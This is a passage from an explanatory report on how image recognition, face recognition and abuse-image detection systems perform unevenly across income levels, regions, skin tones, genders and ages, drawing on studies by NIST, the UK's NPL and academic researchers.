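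Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, examined the differences more systematically. Annotators compared each of about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs with three typical pictures of the same category and ticked which of 16 factors set it apart. They ticked texture for 10.2% of photographs from low-income homes and 2.0% of those from high-income homes. The researchers then examined the mistakes of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. In photographs from low-income homes, texture was 2.7 times as common among the mistakes as overall, objects with something in front of them were 2.2 times as common, and dark lighting was 1.9 times as common. These results suggest that appearance matters more than setting, although background was the factor most associated with mistakes for showers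 and living rooms in low-income homes.

This method is partly circular, because the "typical" pictures were generally those that a standard classifier had recognised with the most confidence. A ticked factor therefore partly means "unlike what classifiers already recognise". Gustafson and colleagues tested the effect of texture more directly by comparing a standard model with one trained to rely less on texture. On the low-income photographs with unusual texture, accuracy rose from 25.2% to 29.3%. Texture is therefore probably a cause of errors, but most of them remained when the model relied on it less.

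### Income against country

To separate the effect of income from that of country, DeVries and colleagues repeated their test on 2,221 photographs from India alone. Accuracy still rose with income, so differences between countries can't be the whole explanation. The researchers conclude that both income and location play a part.

But the Indian result comes from only a few homes. The researchers split the photographs into ten income groups of about 200 each. The full collection averages roughly 80 photographs per home, so if Indian homes were typical, each group covered only two or three homes. One dark house could noticeably lower a group's average. The comparison between countries has the same problem, since 264 homes in 54 countries is about five per country.

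Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023), in *Bridging the Digital Divide*, found further evidence that income matters. They took pictures of toilets, backyards, beds and floors in Nigeria, Colombia and India from a later version of Dollar Street, which has 38,479 photographs from 63 countries, and used CLIP to measure how similar the pictures were. Pictures from poor homes tended to score as more similar to those from poor homes in the other countries than to those from rich homes. CLIP's similarity scores may themselves be skewed, but the result fits the view of Dollar Street's creators that homes differ more by income than by country.

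The collection provides more direct evidence for an effect of income than for a separate effect of country. Gustafson and colleagues counted 2,141 photographs from low-income homes in Africa, more than half of the African total, and none from low-income homes in Europe. Comparing Africa with Europe therefore largely means comparing poor homes with better-off ones.

### Language, picture quality and labels

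*No Filter* (2024) compares models trained only on English-captioned pictures with models trained on pictures from the web worldwide. The English-only models did worse on all four tests of cultural diversity, including Dollar Street, and the filter reduced accuracy most on low-income and non-Western homes. They did better on ImageNet and COCO, which contain mostly Western pictures. The comparison is evidence of causation because the researchers changed the training data themselves, but it doesn't separate the effect of language from that of place, since a filter that discards Hindi captions also discards pictures of Indian kitchens.

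Quality filters can have a similar effect. Developers often use CLIP to discard web pictures that match their captions poorly. But Nwatu and colleagues found that CLIP gives lower match scores to pictures from poor homes even when the caption names the correct category, so a fixed cut-off will tend to remove more of them. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) compares models trained with and without such a filter. Expressed as error rates, its results show that the filter reduced errors on Western tests and increased them on Dollar Street in all five settings compared. In one setting, the Western error fell from 20.4% to 19.5%, while the Dollar Street error rose from 61.0% to 67.1%.

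Gustafson and colleagues found almost no correlation between a test photograph's resolution and whether models recognised the object (an absolute value below 0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Dark lighting does affect recognition, but it may be due to the home as much as the photographer's skill, and people who live in dim rooms will also take dim pictures when they use these systems.

In the same study, how well models did on a category correlated only weakly with its number of training pictures (0.10 to 0.22). A shortage of examples per category is therefore an unlikely explanation. The pictures within a category could still lack variety, since a collection can have thousands of pictures of stoves but hardly any of charcoal stoves.

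The labels are a more serious problem. Dollar Street often labels an object by what the household uses it for. DeVries and colleagues noticed that "refrigerators" in poor homes could be pots and pans used to keep things cool. A system that answers "pot" is then scored as wrong, though most people would say it was right.

Toilet paper is an extreme case. Nwatu and colleagues ranked all the photographs by how well CLIP matched them to the words "toilet paper", and kept as many of the top-ranked photographs as there were true examples. These included 86.5% of the examples from the richest quarter of the collection and 7.3% of those from the poorest. But the examples include grass, leaves, newspaper and water, and failing to match a leaf to the words "toilet paper" is hardly a failure of recognition. The researchers say one would expect CLIP to do poorly on such pictures.

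Gustafson and colleagues found that their annotators disagreed with the category of 18.1% of the photographs. They then showed these photographs to people in several countries. People from the photograph's own region rejected the label in 49.1% of judgments, and people from elsewhere did so in 46.8%, so outsiders' ignorance of local objects is not the main reason for the disputes. If about half of the disputed labels are wrong, about 9% of all the photographs are mislabeled. Sofas, refrigerators, kitchen sinks and wall clocks are among the most disputed categories, and were among those with the widest income gaps in the 2019 test. Some of the measured gap therefore probably comes from the labels rather than the systems.

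Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Culture Affordance Atlas* that 38% of the labels did not match the object shown. They used language models to name the object in each photograph and compare that name with the category. This method probably counts more mismatches than human judges would. Their examples include a straw mat labelled "bed", and charcoal that a household in Malawi uses to clean teeth, labelled "toothpaste".

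They then described each category by its function, for example replacing "bed" with "object that provides a place to sleep". This reduced the gap between the richer and poorer halves of the collection by 6 percentage points for the median category, but it made CLIP less accurate overall. A phrase about cleaning dishes, for instance, brought up pictures of cutlery. Combining the name and the function worked better, with marked gains for poorer homes and slight losses for richer ones. Since the researchers changed only the wording, CLIP must already have learned something useful about these objects that it didn't use when given only their category names.

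### Whether better models close the gap

*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) tested 98 models, from older ones trained on ImageNet to CLIP models trained on two billion captioned pictures, and counted only each model's top answer. Models that did better on ImageNet also did better on Dollar Street, but their accuracy rose almost twice as fast on European photographs as on African ones. The accuracy gap between the two regions was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest.

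A tripled gap can mean different things, because a model that recognises almost nothing can't have a large one. The figures in this example are invented:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in Europe | 10% | 60% |
| Accuracy in Africa | 6% | 48% |
| Gap in percentage points | 4 | 12 |
| African accuracy as a share of European accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| African errors for every European error | 1.04 | 1.30 |

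The absolute gap has tripled. The relative gap has narrowed when measured by correct answers but widened when measured by errors. The absolute gap is probably the most useful of these measures for a blind person who uses a program to identify objects, because it is the number of extra mistakes per hundred objects.

In the models Richards and colleagues tested, the relative gap in correct answers narrowed only when accuracy on European photographs more than tripled. The absolute gap changed much less among the stronger models. It averaged 14.5 points for ResNets, an older and widely used design, and was 17.0 points for the best CLIP model.

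The researchers also used GeoDE, a set of 61,000 photographs of 40 kinds of object, taken by people in six world regions. The gaps on GeoDE were smaller, at 5.0 points for ResNets and 6.5 for the best CLIP model, and progress on ImageNet did not predict any narrowing. GeoDE relies on crowd workers, who need a camera and an internet connection, so it may include few of the poorest homes, which could explain the smaller gaps.

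Making models larger or training them on more pictures did not close the gap on either test. On average it seemed to widen the gap, but the results were too uncertain to be sure. DINOv2, a mid-sized model whose makers selected its training data automatically, had the smallest gap on GeoDE, at 2.5 points, but it still had a substantial gap on Dollar Street.

Nwatu and colleagues compared three sizes of CLIP. In the smallest model, the average match score was 0.023 higher for the quarter of photographs from the richest homes than for the quarter from the poorest. In the largest model, it was 0.042 higher. These differences were 9% and 12% of the richer homes' score, so the gap was larger in the largest model in both absolute and relative terms. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the largest model also had different training data and match scores from different models may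 not be on the same scale.

Nwatu and colleagues repeated their test of function descriptions on SigLIP 2, a newer model released in 2025. The descriptions reduced the income gap by 11 percentage points, so the model still recognised objects from richer homes more reliably when given ordinary category names. *GeoDiv* (2026) reports a related problem in image generators, with newer models showing less variety in objects and backgrounds than older ones.

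In *STAMP* (September 2026), Mahbub and Biswas largely predicted how 27 ImageNet models would rank on 1,600 Dollar Street photographs without using any of those photographs. Their method checks how consistently a model responds to different ImageNet pictures of the same thing, and the predicted ranking had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the actual one. This could help a developer choose a model, but a model can move up a ranking of average accuracy while its accuracy gap between rich and poor homes stays the same or grows.

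Gustafson and colleagues found a 25.7% drop from high to low incomes for CLIP in 2023, but this does not show that the 10% gap of 2019 has more than doubled, because the two studies used different income groups and different scoring. In 2019 a person decided whether a label was close enough, while in 2023 CLIP's labels could come only from Dollar Street's own category names, including the doubtful ones.

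Richards and colleagues still provide the best available comparison of many models. They found that accuracy improved everywhere but the absolute gap on Dollar Street grew. It is unclear whether the relative gap has shrunk, and the answer may depend on whether one counts correct answers or errors. None of these studies tests the large AI assistants that people were using to identify objects in late 2026. A test of those assistants would also need better data, because Dollar Street has only 45 photographs from Canada, all from one household. Text data sorted by country are also scarce. In *AtlasNLP*, Nwatu, Amare and colleagues (2026) found that 121 of 197 countries each had ten or fewer research datasets clearly linked to them.

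## Face recognition built in different countries

The image collections in the earlier cases drew heavily on the same few countries, so developers could rarely compare them with a collection skewed in another direction. Face recognition allows such a comparison, because teams in China, Japan, Korea, Germany, France and the United States have all built systems for the same task, probably from different photographs. Testing these systems on the same faces makes a natural experiment, a comparison that resembles an experiment although no researcher arranged it. If systems work best on people who resemble those in their training data, East Asian systems should do relatively well on East Asian faces, and Western systems on white faces.

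### From two photographs to a decision

A face recognition system finds the face in a photograph and converts it into a list of numbers called a feature vector. A neural network trained on many photographs labelled by identity usually does the conversion. Most of the people the system is used on do not appear in its training photographs. To compare two photographs, the system computes a similarity score from their vectors and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold chosen in advance.

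One-to-one matching answers a single question, such as whether a traveller is the person in a passport photograph. It can go wrong in two ways. A false match occurs when two different people score at or above the threshold, and a missed match occurs when two photographs of one person score below it. For a threshold T, the rates are

false match rate = (pairs of different people scoring T or more) / (all pairs of different people)

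missed match rate = (pairs of the same person scoring below T) / (all pairs of the same person).

Raising the match threshold T lowers the false match rate and raises the missed match rate. When face recognition is used to unlock a phone, a missed match usually means the owner has to try again, while a false match lets a stranger in. In a one-to-many search, which compares one photograph with a gallery of stored ones, a false match can turn an innocent person into a suspect.

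### The East Asian and Western algorithms of 2006

Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011), in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, used the results of a 2006 competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Five of the algorithms came from China, Japan and Korea, and eight from France, Germany and the United States. The researchers put each algorithm's scores on a common scale and added them up within each group to make one combined East Asian algorithm and one combined Western algorithm.

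They then compared the two on 205,114 pairs of East Asian faces and about 3.4 million pairs of white faces, all of people aged 18 to 35. One photograph in each pair had studio-style lighting, and the other was taken somewhere less controlled, such as a corridor. At the low false match rates that security systems need, the East Asian algorithm was more accurate on East Asian faces and the Western algorithm was more accurate on white faces. Both algorithms were tested on the same photographs, so bad lighting or an unusually difficult set of faces can't easily explain why the more accurate algorithm differed between the two groups.

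False pairs in this test could combine a man with a woman, which made many of them easy. The researchers therefore ran a smaller test on 40 East Asian and 40 white pairs, each of the same sex, and measured accuracy across all thresholds. This time both algorithms did better on white faces, but the advantage was far larger for the Western algorithm. Twenty-six students at a Texas university judged the same pairs. The white students were much better at white faces, and the East Asian students were slightly better at East Asian ones.

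The smaller test supports the idea that origin matters, but it did not show the clean reversal seen in the larger test. Shared training data may be the reason. All the teams had taken part in an earlier competition whose faces were 70% white and 22% East Asian, and Phillips and colleagues think they probably all trained on data from that competition. The East Asian teams may then have added more East Asian faces of their own. The researchers could not check because the teams had submitted finished programs without their training data.

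### NIST's 2019 test

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) made a much larger comparison in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, testing 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four US government sources: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the others, the researchers used country of birth and limited the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration, where birthplace is a reasonable guide to ethnicity.

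False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while missed match rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. In the good-quality application photographs, false matches were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among those born in Eastern Europe. False matches were also two to five times as common among women as among men, and more common among children and the elderly.

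A number of algorithms developed in China did not follow this pattern. Their false match rates on East Asian faces were low, sometimes lower than on white faces. Grother and colleagues connect this with the 2011 result and treat the developer's location as a stand-in for the racial make-up of the training data. Every algorithm was tested on the same photographs, so the reversal is strong evidence that East Asian faces are not inherently harder to tell apart.

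Public debate at the time relied heavily on *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. It found that commercial programs for guessing gender from a face did poorly on Black women. Such programs work from a single photograph and do not compare identities, so the study's error rates can't show how often a police search will produce the wrong person. Grother and colleagues complain that people widely cited the study against face recognition, which it had not tested. They nevertheless list work of this kind among their own motives, and they also accept that a person's group can have a sizeable effect on how well a program handles their face.

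### The gaps in late 2025

NIST still tests new algorithms, and its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, reports that leading algorithms are very accurate but generally still have different error rates for different demographic groups. For example, an algorithm from the company Innovatrics was tested at a threshold meant to give about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. Its false match rate was about one in 16,000 for pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about one in 72 for pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

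NIST also runs one-to-many searches against a gallery of about 350,000 people born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, South Asia or East Asia. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the gallery return a wrong match. In one highlighted result, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times higher, or roughly 40%. This is partly because the gallery has more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which creates more chances of a wrong match. Correcting for this reduces the factor to about 60. In another highlighted result, no group's rate was more than three times that of the Eastern European women.

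The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, had responded to the 2019 test by pointing to false match rates below 1% despite the size of the differences. That is reassuring for someone unlocking a phone, but much less so for a search. NIST gives the example of a gallery with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and a false match rate of one in 100,000 for women and one in 10 million for men. Ignoring matches between the sexes, the expected number of false matches per search is

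women: 20,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.2

men: 80,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.008.

After 1,000 searches for women and 1,000 for men, none of whom are in the gallery, there will be about 200 false matches among the women and eight among the men, even though women make up only a fifth of the gallery. (Some search algorithms adjust their scores to the gallery, and this arithmetic does not fit them.)

Such errors have already harmed people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. It also describes how regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years, noting that false matches were more common in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

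### A test of the British police system

British police compare photographs of unknown suspects with custody photographs in the Police National Database. The search software is version 5.5 of a product from the German company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested it for the report *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). NPL photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, roughly 30,000 from each of six groups. "Asian" here mainly means Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi.

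With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But a search without a threshold always returns somebody, even when the person being searched for is not in the database. The table shows how often the software found people who were in the database, and how often it returned a wrong match for people who were not.

| Group | Wrong match at 0.7 | Wrong match at 0.8 | Right match at 0.8 | Right match at 0.9 |
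|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 98.9% | 83.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 98.8% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the overall rate of wrong matches was 2.7%, which is a poor guide to the rate for any of the six groups. Even the 5.5% rate for all Black volunteers is an average of very different rates for women and men. The rate for Black women was 9.9%, but this is based on only 60 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. NPL still found the difference between Black women and Black men statistically significant.

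At 0.9 the test produced no wrong matches, but the software missed 17% of searches for Black men and only 1% of those for Asian men. Wrong matches could still occur in real use because, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the real database has more than 19 million custody photographs, about 100 times as many as the test.

The people at risk from a wrong match are those already in the database. NPL points out that the mix of people the police search for can affect who appears in the results more than the software's bias does. It recalculated the results at a threshold of 0.7 as if the searches followed national arrest figures, in which about 69% of people in the six groups are white men and 1% are Black women. White men then made up 29% of the top wrong matches. Black women made up 9%, down from 37% when every group was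 searched for equally, but still about nine times their share of arrests.

The Home Office's Cognitec software is also old. Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions are more accurate and much less biased (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office plans to use an algorithm from the French company Idemia in a new national service. NPL tested the algorithm with similar methods, and the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that some settings combine high accuracy with no significant variation between groups. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports 100% right matches and no wrong ones in every group at those settings.

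### Training data, cameras or the threshold

Poor photography mainly causes missed matches, because it can make two pictures of the same person look different. Underexposure removes detail from dark skin, and a badly placed camera photographs very tall people at an angle. In the 2019 test's mugshots, which police take to a standard designed for both dark and light skin, Black people had the lowest missed match rate of any group. In the border photographs, which are taken more hastily, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest. The two sets contain different people, and Grother and colleagues warn that the mugshot result may partly reflect how many years passed between photographs. Photography is still a likely cause of missed matches, but it is a poor explanation for the hundredfold differences in false matches, which appear even in good portraits.

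Using one threshold for everyone has a larger effect on false matches. NIST explains that a system usually cannot adjust itself to the person in the photograph. If one group's scores tend to be higher, a shared threshold will give that group more false matches and fewer missed ones. A separate threshold for each group could correct this, though the system would first have to guess each person's ethnicity.

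NPL's results suggest that most of the gap between Asian and white volunteers comes from the shared threshold. If the police used 0.85 for Asian people and 0.8 for white people, the groups would be almost equal. The software would find 99.2% of the Asian volunteers and 98.7% of the white ones, with wrong matches in 0.2% and 0.04% of searches. The same adjustment does not work for Black volunteers. At 0.85 the software found 96.8% of them and gave wrong matches in 0.6% of searches, both worse than its results for white volunteers at 0.8. It seems to be less able to tell Black faces apart, whatever the threshold.

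The shared threshold can't explain the 2011 reversal either, because Phillips and colleagues compared the two algorithms at equal false match rates within each group of faces, which let the threshold vary between groups. Training data is the most natural explanation for that result and for the results of the Chinese algorithms in 2019, but the developer's country is only indirect evidence of what the training data contained. Companies rarely disclose their training data, and NIST receives only the finished algorithms. Developers anywhere can also use large sets of labelled faces from the web, so a Chinese company may train on photos of American celebrities.

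A developer's country can influence an algorithm in other ways. A company that tests its product mainly on Chinese faces will notice false matches among them and work to reduce them, whatever faces it trained on. Companies from the same region can also get very different results, as Cognitec and Idemia did in Britain. In 2019, Grother and colleagues detected no differences in false matches for some one-to-many algorithms, including some from Idemia and the Japanese company NEC. Some developers adjust each score based on the scores of the rest of the gallery, which might even out false matches without new training data.

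NIST has become firmer about the cause of differences in false matches. Its 2019 report says that it did not analyse cause and effect. *FRTE Demographics*, a NIST web page with results from March 2025, says that these differences "can occur" when a group is under-represented in training. NIST's December 2025 slides say that they occur because developers do not train on diverse data and do not train their algorithms to equalise false matches. This is probably right, but it is still an inference. To confirm it, someone would have to train the same algorithm on different sets of faces and compare the results.

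### What a better average does for the worst-served group

Making an algorithm more accurate can reduce missed matches for everyone. Missed match rates in the 2019 test ranged from below 0.5% to above 10%, and an algorithm that misses almost nobody can't have a large gap in missed matches between groups. False matches are different, because testers often fix the average rate in advance. In its one-to-one tests of false matches, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall rate of 3 in 100,000, or about one in 33,000. Suppose ten groups supply equal numbers of comparisons, and one group's false match rate is 100 times that of the other nine. The algorithm would still meet the overall rate if its false match rate were one in 363,000 for each of the nine groups and one in 3,600 for the tenth. A developer could then halve the number of missed matches and rise in the rankings while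 the tenth group's false match rate stayed the same. Grother and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that their tests mainly gave developers a reason to reduce missed matches overall.

NIST now advises operators to set the threshold according to the group with the most false matches. This reduces false matches in that group, but the system then finds fewer of the people operators are looking for, and the drop can be larger for some groups, as it was for Black men in the British test. Operators may also resist. Wilding and Boffey report that British police forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

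## Detecting images of child sexual abuse

It is illegal for civilians to possess images of child sexual abuse, so researchers can't look at them to see why a classifier failed, as they could when one mistook a bar of soap for cheese. Developers therefore build detection systems without seeing the images they want to detect, mostly by training on other pictures. This makes coverage gaps more likely and harder to find.

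The volume of material creates demand for automated detection. *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction* (Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received more than 36 million reports of suspected exploitation in 2023, with more than 100 million image and video files. Police officers cannot look through that many files, and the work does lasting psychological harm to some of them.

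### Lists of known images and classifiers for new ones

Some tools search for copies of known images. When an analyst confirms that an image is illegal, software turns the file into a hash, a short string of letters and numbers that identifies it. Police and internet companies can then compare the hashes of other files with a list of known hashes, and nobody has to look at the image again. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, describes its process in *Our Methodology and Data Standards*. Its list held about 2.9 million hashes at the end of 2024, according to the IWF's *Imagery assessment*.

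Matching images against a list of known ones does not involve learning from examples, so a child's skin tone or home does not affect it. But the list can only include images that someone has reported and an analyst has confirmed, and countries differ in how much they contribute. In 2018, The Express Tribune's *More boys suffer online sex abuse than thought* reported that fewer than half of the world's countries were connected to the database run by the international police organisation INTERPOL. Only a few of those were in Asia, and none were in Africa. More countries may have joined since, but at the time an image made and shared within Africa was probably less likely to reach the database.

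The other family consists of classifiers, which score images that no analyst has seen. Police use them mainly for triage, so that an officer searching a seized hard drive can start with the files most likely to show abuse. *Seeing without Looking* (Laranjeira, Macedo and colleagues, 2022) argues that classifiers should be used only for triage and that people should decide the doubtful cases.

### Why researchers train on substitutes

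Laranjeira and colleagues, one of whom had worked with the Brazilian police data before, believe the real images should always stay with the police, to protect the children in them. A trained model can also leak parts of its training data. Coelho and colleagues note that the British government forbids anyone, including police officers, to train models on its national database of these images. Usually a researcher develops a program elsewhere, and a police partner runs it on the real images and sends back only the totals.

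Restricting access protects the children but makes the research hard to check. Outsiders can't inspect the data or, in most cases, the models. Each research team works with its own local police force, so there is no common test for comparing systems.

Researchers therefore train on what Coelho and colleagues call proxy tasks, related problems for which the data is legal. (Unlike a proxy label, which replaces the right answer to a problem, a proxy task replaces the whole problem.) The usual approach combines two proxy tasks, detecting nudity and estimating age. The system flags an image if it seems to contain both nudity and a child.

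One way a system like this can fail is by missing an abused child, which happens if either part fails. Suppose the nudity part works for 90% of abuse images and the age part for 80%, and their errors are unrelated. The system then finds 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the images. If the age part works for only 60% of children from some region, the system finds 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the images of those children.

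A detector that checks images for both children and nudity can also lead to a family being wrongly accused. In an ordinary family photograph of a small child, the age check correctly detects a child, so only the nudity check can prevent a false alarm. If an officer reviews the image, the mistake may take a minute to correct. If a company reports the family without reviewing the image, the parents may have to explain themselves to the police, much as a caseworker can visit a family that a risk score wrongly flagged.

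The accuracy of each part for different groups therefore matters a great deal, but researchers seldom examine it. *Child Sexual Abuse Datasets*, a 2025 systematic review of both the police datasets and the substitutes, finds that research in the field has focused on how well algorithms perform and neglected the diversity, documentation and fairness of the data.

Many projects also use the same few substitutes. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) examined 50 academic projects and found that 13 had used a nudity dataset called NudeNet and 29 had used the classifier or model of the same name. Any bias in such a widely used tool will spread to the systems built on it. C3P also warns that careless collection has put known abuse images into datasets of this type, so a substitute may itself be illegal.

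### Nudity and skin

Early nudity detectors looked for areas of skin, so someone had to decide which colours counted as skin. Laranjeira and colleagues used fixed colour limits of this kind in their analysis to find skin in pictures of faces. A program that uses such limits misses skin that falls outside them because of its natural colour or the light in the room.

Later classifiers learn from examples, mostly of adults. Yahoo's OpenNSFW learned only from adult pornography, yet Laranjeira and colleagues cite a comparison in which it was more than 87% accurate on a Spanish police database. But nudity is not the same as abuse. Coelho and colleagues cite interviews in which investigators said that nudity alone does not make an image indecent, and that other images of the same child can be better evidence.

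In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (2024), Leu, Nakashima and Garcia tested three "not safe for work" (NSFW) classifiers that developers use to remove sexual images from datasets or from the output of image generators. They ran each classifier on harmless photographs from Conceptual Captions, one of the collections of captioned web images discussed earlier, so every flag was a false positive. The table gives the false positive rates.

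| Group | NSFW-CNN | CLIP-classifier | CLIP-distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.2% | 18.5% | 5.5% |
| Men | 0.2% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 8.4% | 5.2% |
| Darker skin | 0.1% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Aged 0–14 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Aged 15–29 | 0.9% | 12.3% | 6.8% |
| Aged 30–64 | 0.4% | 3.5% | 4.0% |

One classifier flagged women 28 times as often as men, and Leu and colleagues found that it relied heavily on women's faces. Two of the three classifiers flagged children at a higher rate than any other age group. Many of the flagged pictures of children were ordinary baby photographs, which suggests that bare skin played a part, though the researchers say the reason for the higher rate is still unclear. The sample had only 745 photographs of children, so the rates of 1.1% and 1.2% come from eight and nine photographs.

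Even the lowest of these rates would be a problem on a large scale. In a million harmless photographs of children, a false positive rate of 1.1% would produce about 11,000 false alarms, and a rate of 9.1% about 91,000. These numbers are only a rough guide, because pictures from the web may differ from those in family albums. Families also differ in what small children wear at home or in hot weather. A classifier could therefore raise more false alarms in one country than in another even if it treated each kind of photograph the same way in both.

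The results for skin tone are harder to interpret. All three classifiers raised fewer false alarms for people with darker skin. A classifier may do this because it gives lower scores to all images of people with darker skin, whether or not they are sexual, in which case it will also miss more of the images it should catch. Leu and colleagues did not measure missed images, because they had no reliable set of sexual images to test on and had ethical objections to downloading one. The two groups may also differ in other ways. If women make up more of the lighter-skinned group, for instance, some of the apparent effect of skin tone is an effect of gender. There were also eight times as many photographs of people with lighter skin, and the rate of 0.1% for darker skin comes from a single photograph.

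### Estimating age

Programs that estimate age usually work from faces, and large collections of faces also have gaps. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) examined widely used collections, including CelebA and VGGFace2, and found substantial imbalances in skin tone. Few collections include many children. Laranjeira and colleagues describe one that fills this gap with more than 19,000 faces of under-18s from Flickr, a site with far more photographs of Switzerland than of Sierra Leone. They also point out that gathering children's pictures from search engines falls short of UNICEF's standards for handling data about children.

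People also find it hard to judge age, especially with older teenagers. Laranjeira and colleagues cite a study in which medical experts on adolescent development mistook two out of three young-looking adult women in images for adolescents. INTERPOL's *Study finds boys and very young children at greater risk* (2018) reports that victims' ages are difficult to determine accurately, "particularly across ethnic groups". If experts misjudge the ages of children from unfamiliar groups, the labels they give to training images will contain the same errors.

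To measure a program's error by region of birth, a tester needs photographs of people whose birthplace and date of birth are on record. The direction of the error matters as much as its size. Suppose a program is correct on average for people born in one region but adds two years to the age of everyone born in another. With a cut-off at 18, it will treat the second region's 16- and 17-year-olds as adults, and the system will miss images of them. If it subtracts two years, it will treat 18- and 19-year-olds as children, and the system will flag legal images of adults. The average size of the error for the second region is two years in both cases, so if a developer reports only that figure, the police cannot tell which mistake to expect.

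When Laranjeira and colleagues ran an age estimator on Brazilian police data, it correctly estimated that most of the children were around 8 to 13 years old, but it overestimated the number of young adults, which is the kind of error that leads to children being missed.

### Rooms and family life

Investigators also look at the surroundings in an image, and most abuse images are taken indoors. Coelho and colleagues therefore tried a third substitute, recognising types of room. They used few-shot learning, in which a model needs only a handful of labelled examples of each type. The model first learns from public photographs to turn scenes into feature vectors, as face recognition systems do with faces. It then compares a new picture with five examples of each type of room and assigns it to the closest type. The model does not change when it processes police images, so police forces could share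 it without risking a leak of those images.

The public test used eight types of place, including bedrooms, children's rooms, living rooms, bathrooms and classrooms. For the police test, a Brazilian Federal Police agent labelled 374 images, chosen at random from an internal collection that also contained harmless pictures and adult pornography. Only six of the eight types appeared in the 374 images.

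| Images tested | Source of the five examples per type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The same public test set | 73.5% accuracy |
| Public | A separate public set | 69.3% accuracy |
| Police | The same police images | 63.4% accuracy |
| Police | A public set | 43.4% balanced accuracy |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each type of room, so rare types count as much as common ones. This makes the last row hard to compare with the others. If the model did well on the most common types, its ordinary accuracy would be higher than 43.4%. The third row's figure is inflated by comparison, because choosing among six types is easier than choosing among eight.

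The model did worse on the police images, and examples from the police collection probably helped. Coelho and colleagues see this as evidence of a domain shift, meaning that the two sets of pictures differ in kind. But the loss can't all be put down to culture. People took or chose the pictures in public scene collections to show a room, while in police material the room is usually just the background. The sample was also small, and one agent labelled all of it. The researchers don't report which countries the rooms were in, so Brazilian homes can't be compared with foreign ones.

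There is still good reason to think that differences between homes play some part. Police officers told the researchers that bedrooms in Places365, the public photo collection on which the test is based, often look "magazine-like". The categories also depend on each room having one purpose and a child having their own room. Where a family cooks, eats and sleeps in one room, "bedroom", "living room" and "child's room" are all correct, but the test accepts only one answer. The model often confused these three types, even on public photographs.

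Researchers could measure how differences between homes affect the model's accuracy without using any illegal images, by running it on ordinary photographs of rooms from Dollar Street, which records each home's country and income. If accuracy fell sharply in poorer homes, differences between homes would probably explain part of the loss on police images. If it barely fell, the way the pictures were taken would be a more likely explanation.

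Coelho and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on images of rooms could recognise abuse images directly. On a police benchmark with two categories, it was right 65.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of its mistakes were other images wrongly labelled as abuse. In a second test with six categories, it often confused ordinary pictures of people with abuse images or pornography. Rooms alone are clearly not enough to identify abuse images, and the researchers suggest combining them with other clues.

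An Australian project called My Pictures Matter collects safe childhood photographs. Information Age reported in 2022 that Monash University and the Australian Federal Police had asked adults to donate 100,000 pictures of themselves as children, with formal consent. The collection is meant to teach a model what safe pictures look like so that it can flag images that differ from them.

Using donated pictures solves the problem of consent, but it makes the choice of donors very important. If few donors grew up in crowded homes, or in families that dressed differently, a model of normal childhood may flag ordinary pictures from such families as suspicious. The project also refuses all pictures of naked children, even in the bath. That is a sensible precaution, but it leaves out the harmless pictures that a detector is most likely to flag. Nina Lewis, a researcher on the project, said the team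 expected imbalances in ethnicity and age, and in the age of the photographs.

### The children in a Brazilian police dataset

Laranjeira and colleagues examined one of the few sets of real images in the research literature. The Brazilian Federal Police helped produce it to test detection systems. It has 2,138 images. By its makers' usual criteria, 836 show child abuse, 285 are adult pornography, and the rest are neither. A police expert ran the analysis on police servers and gave the other researchers only aggregate statistics.

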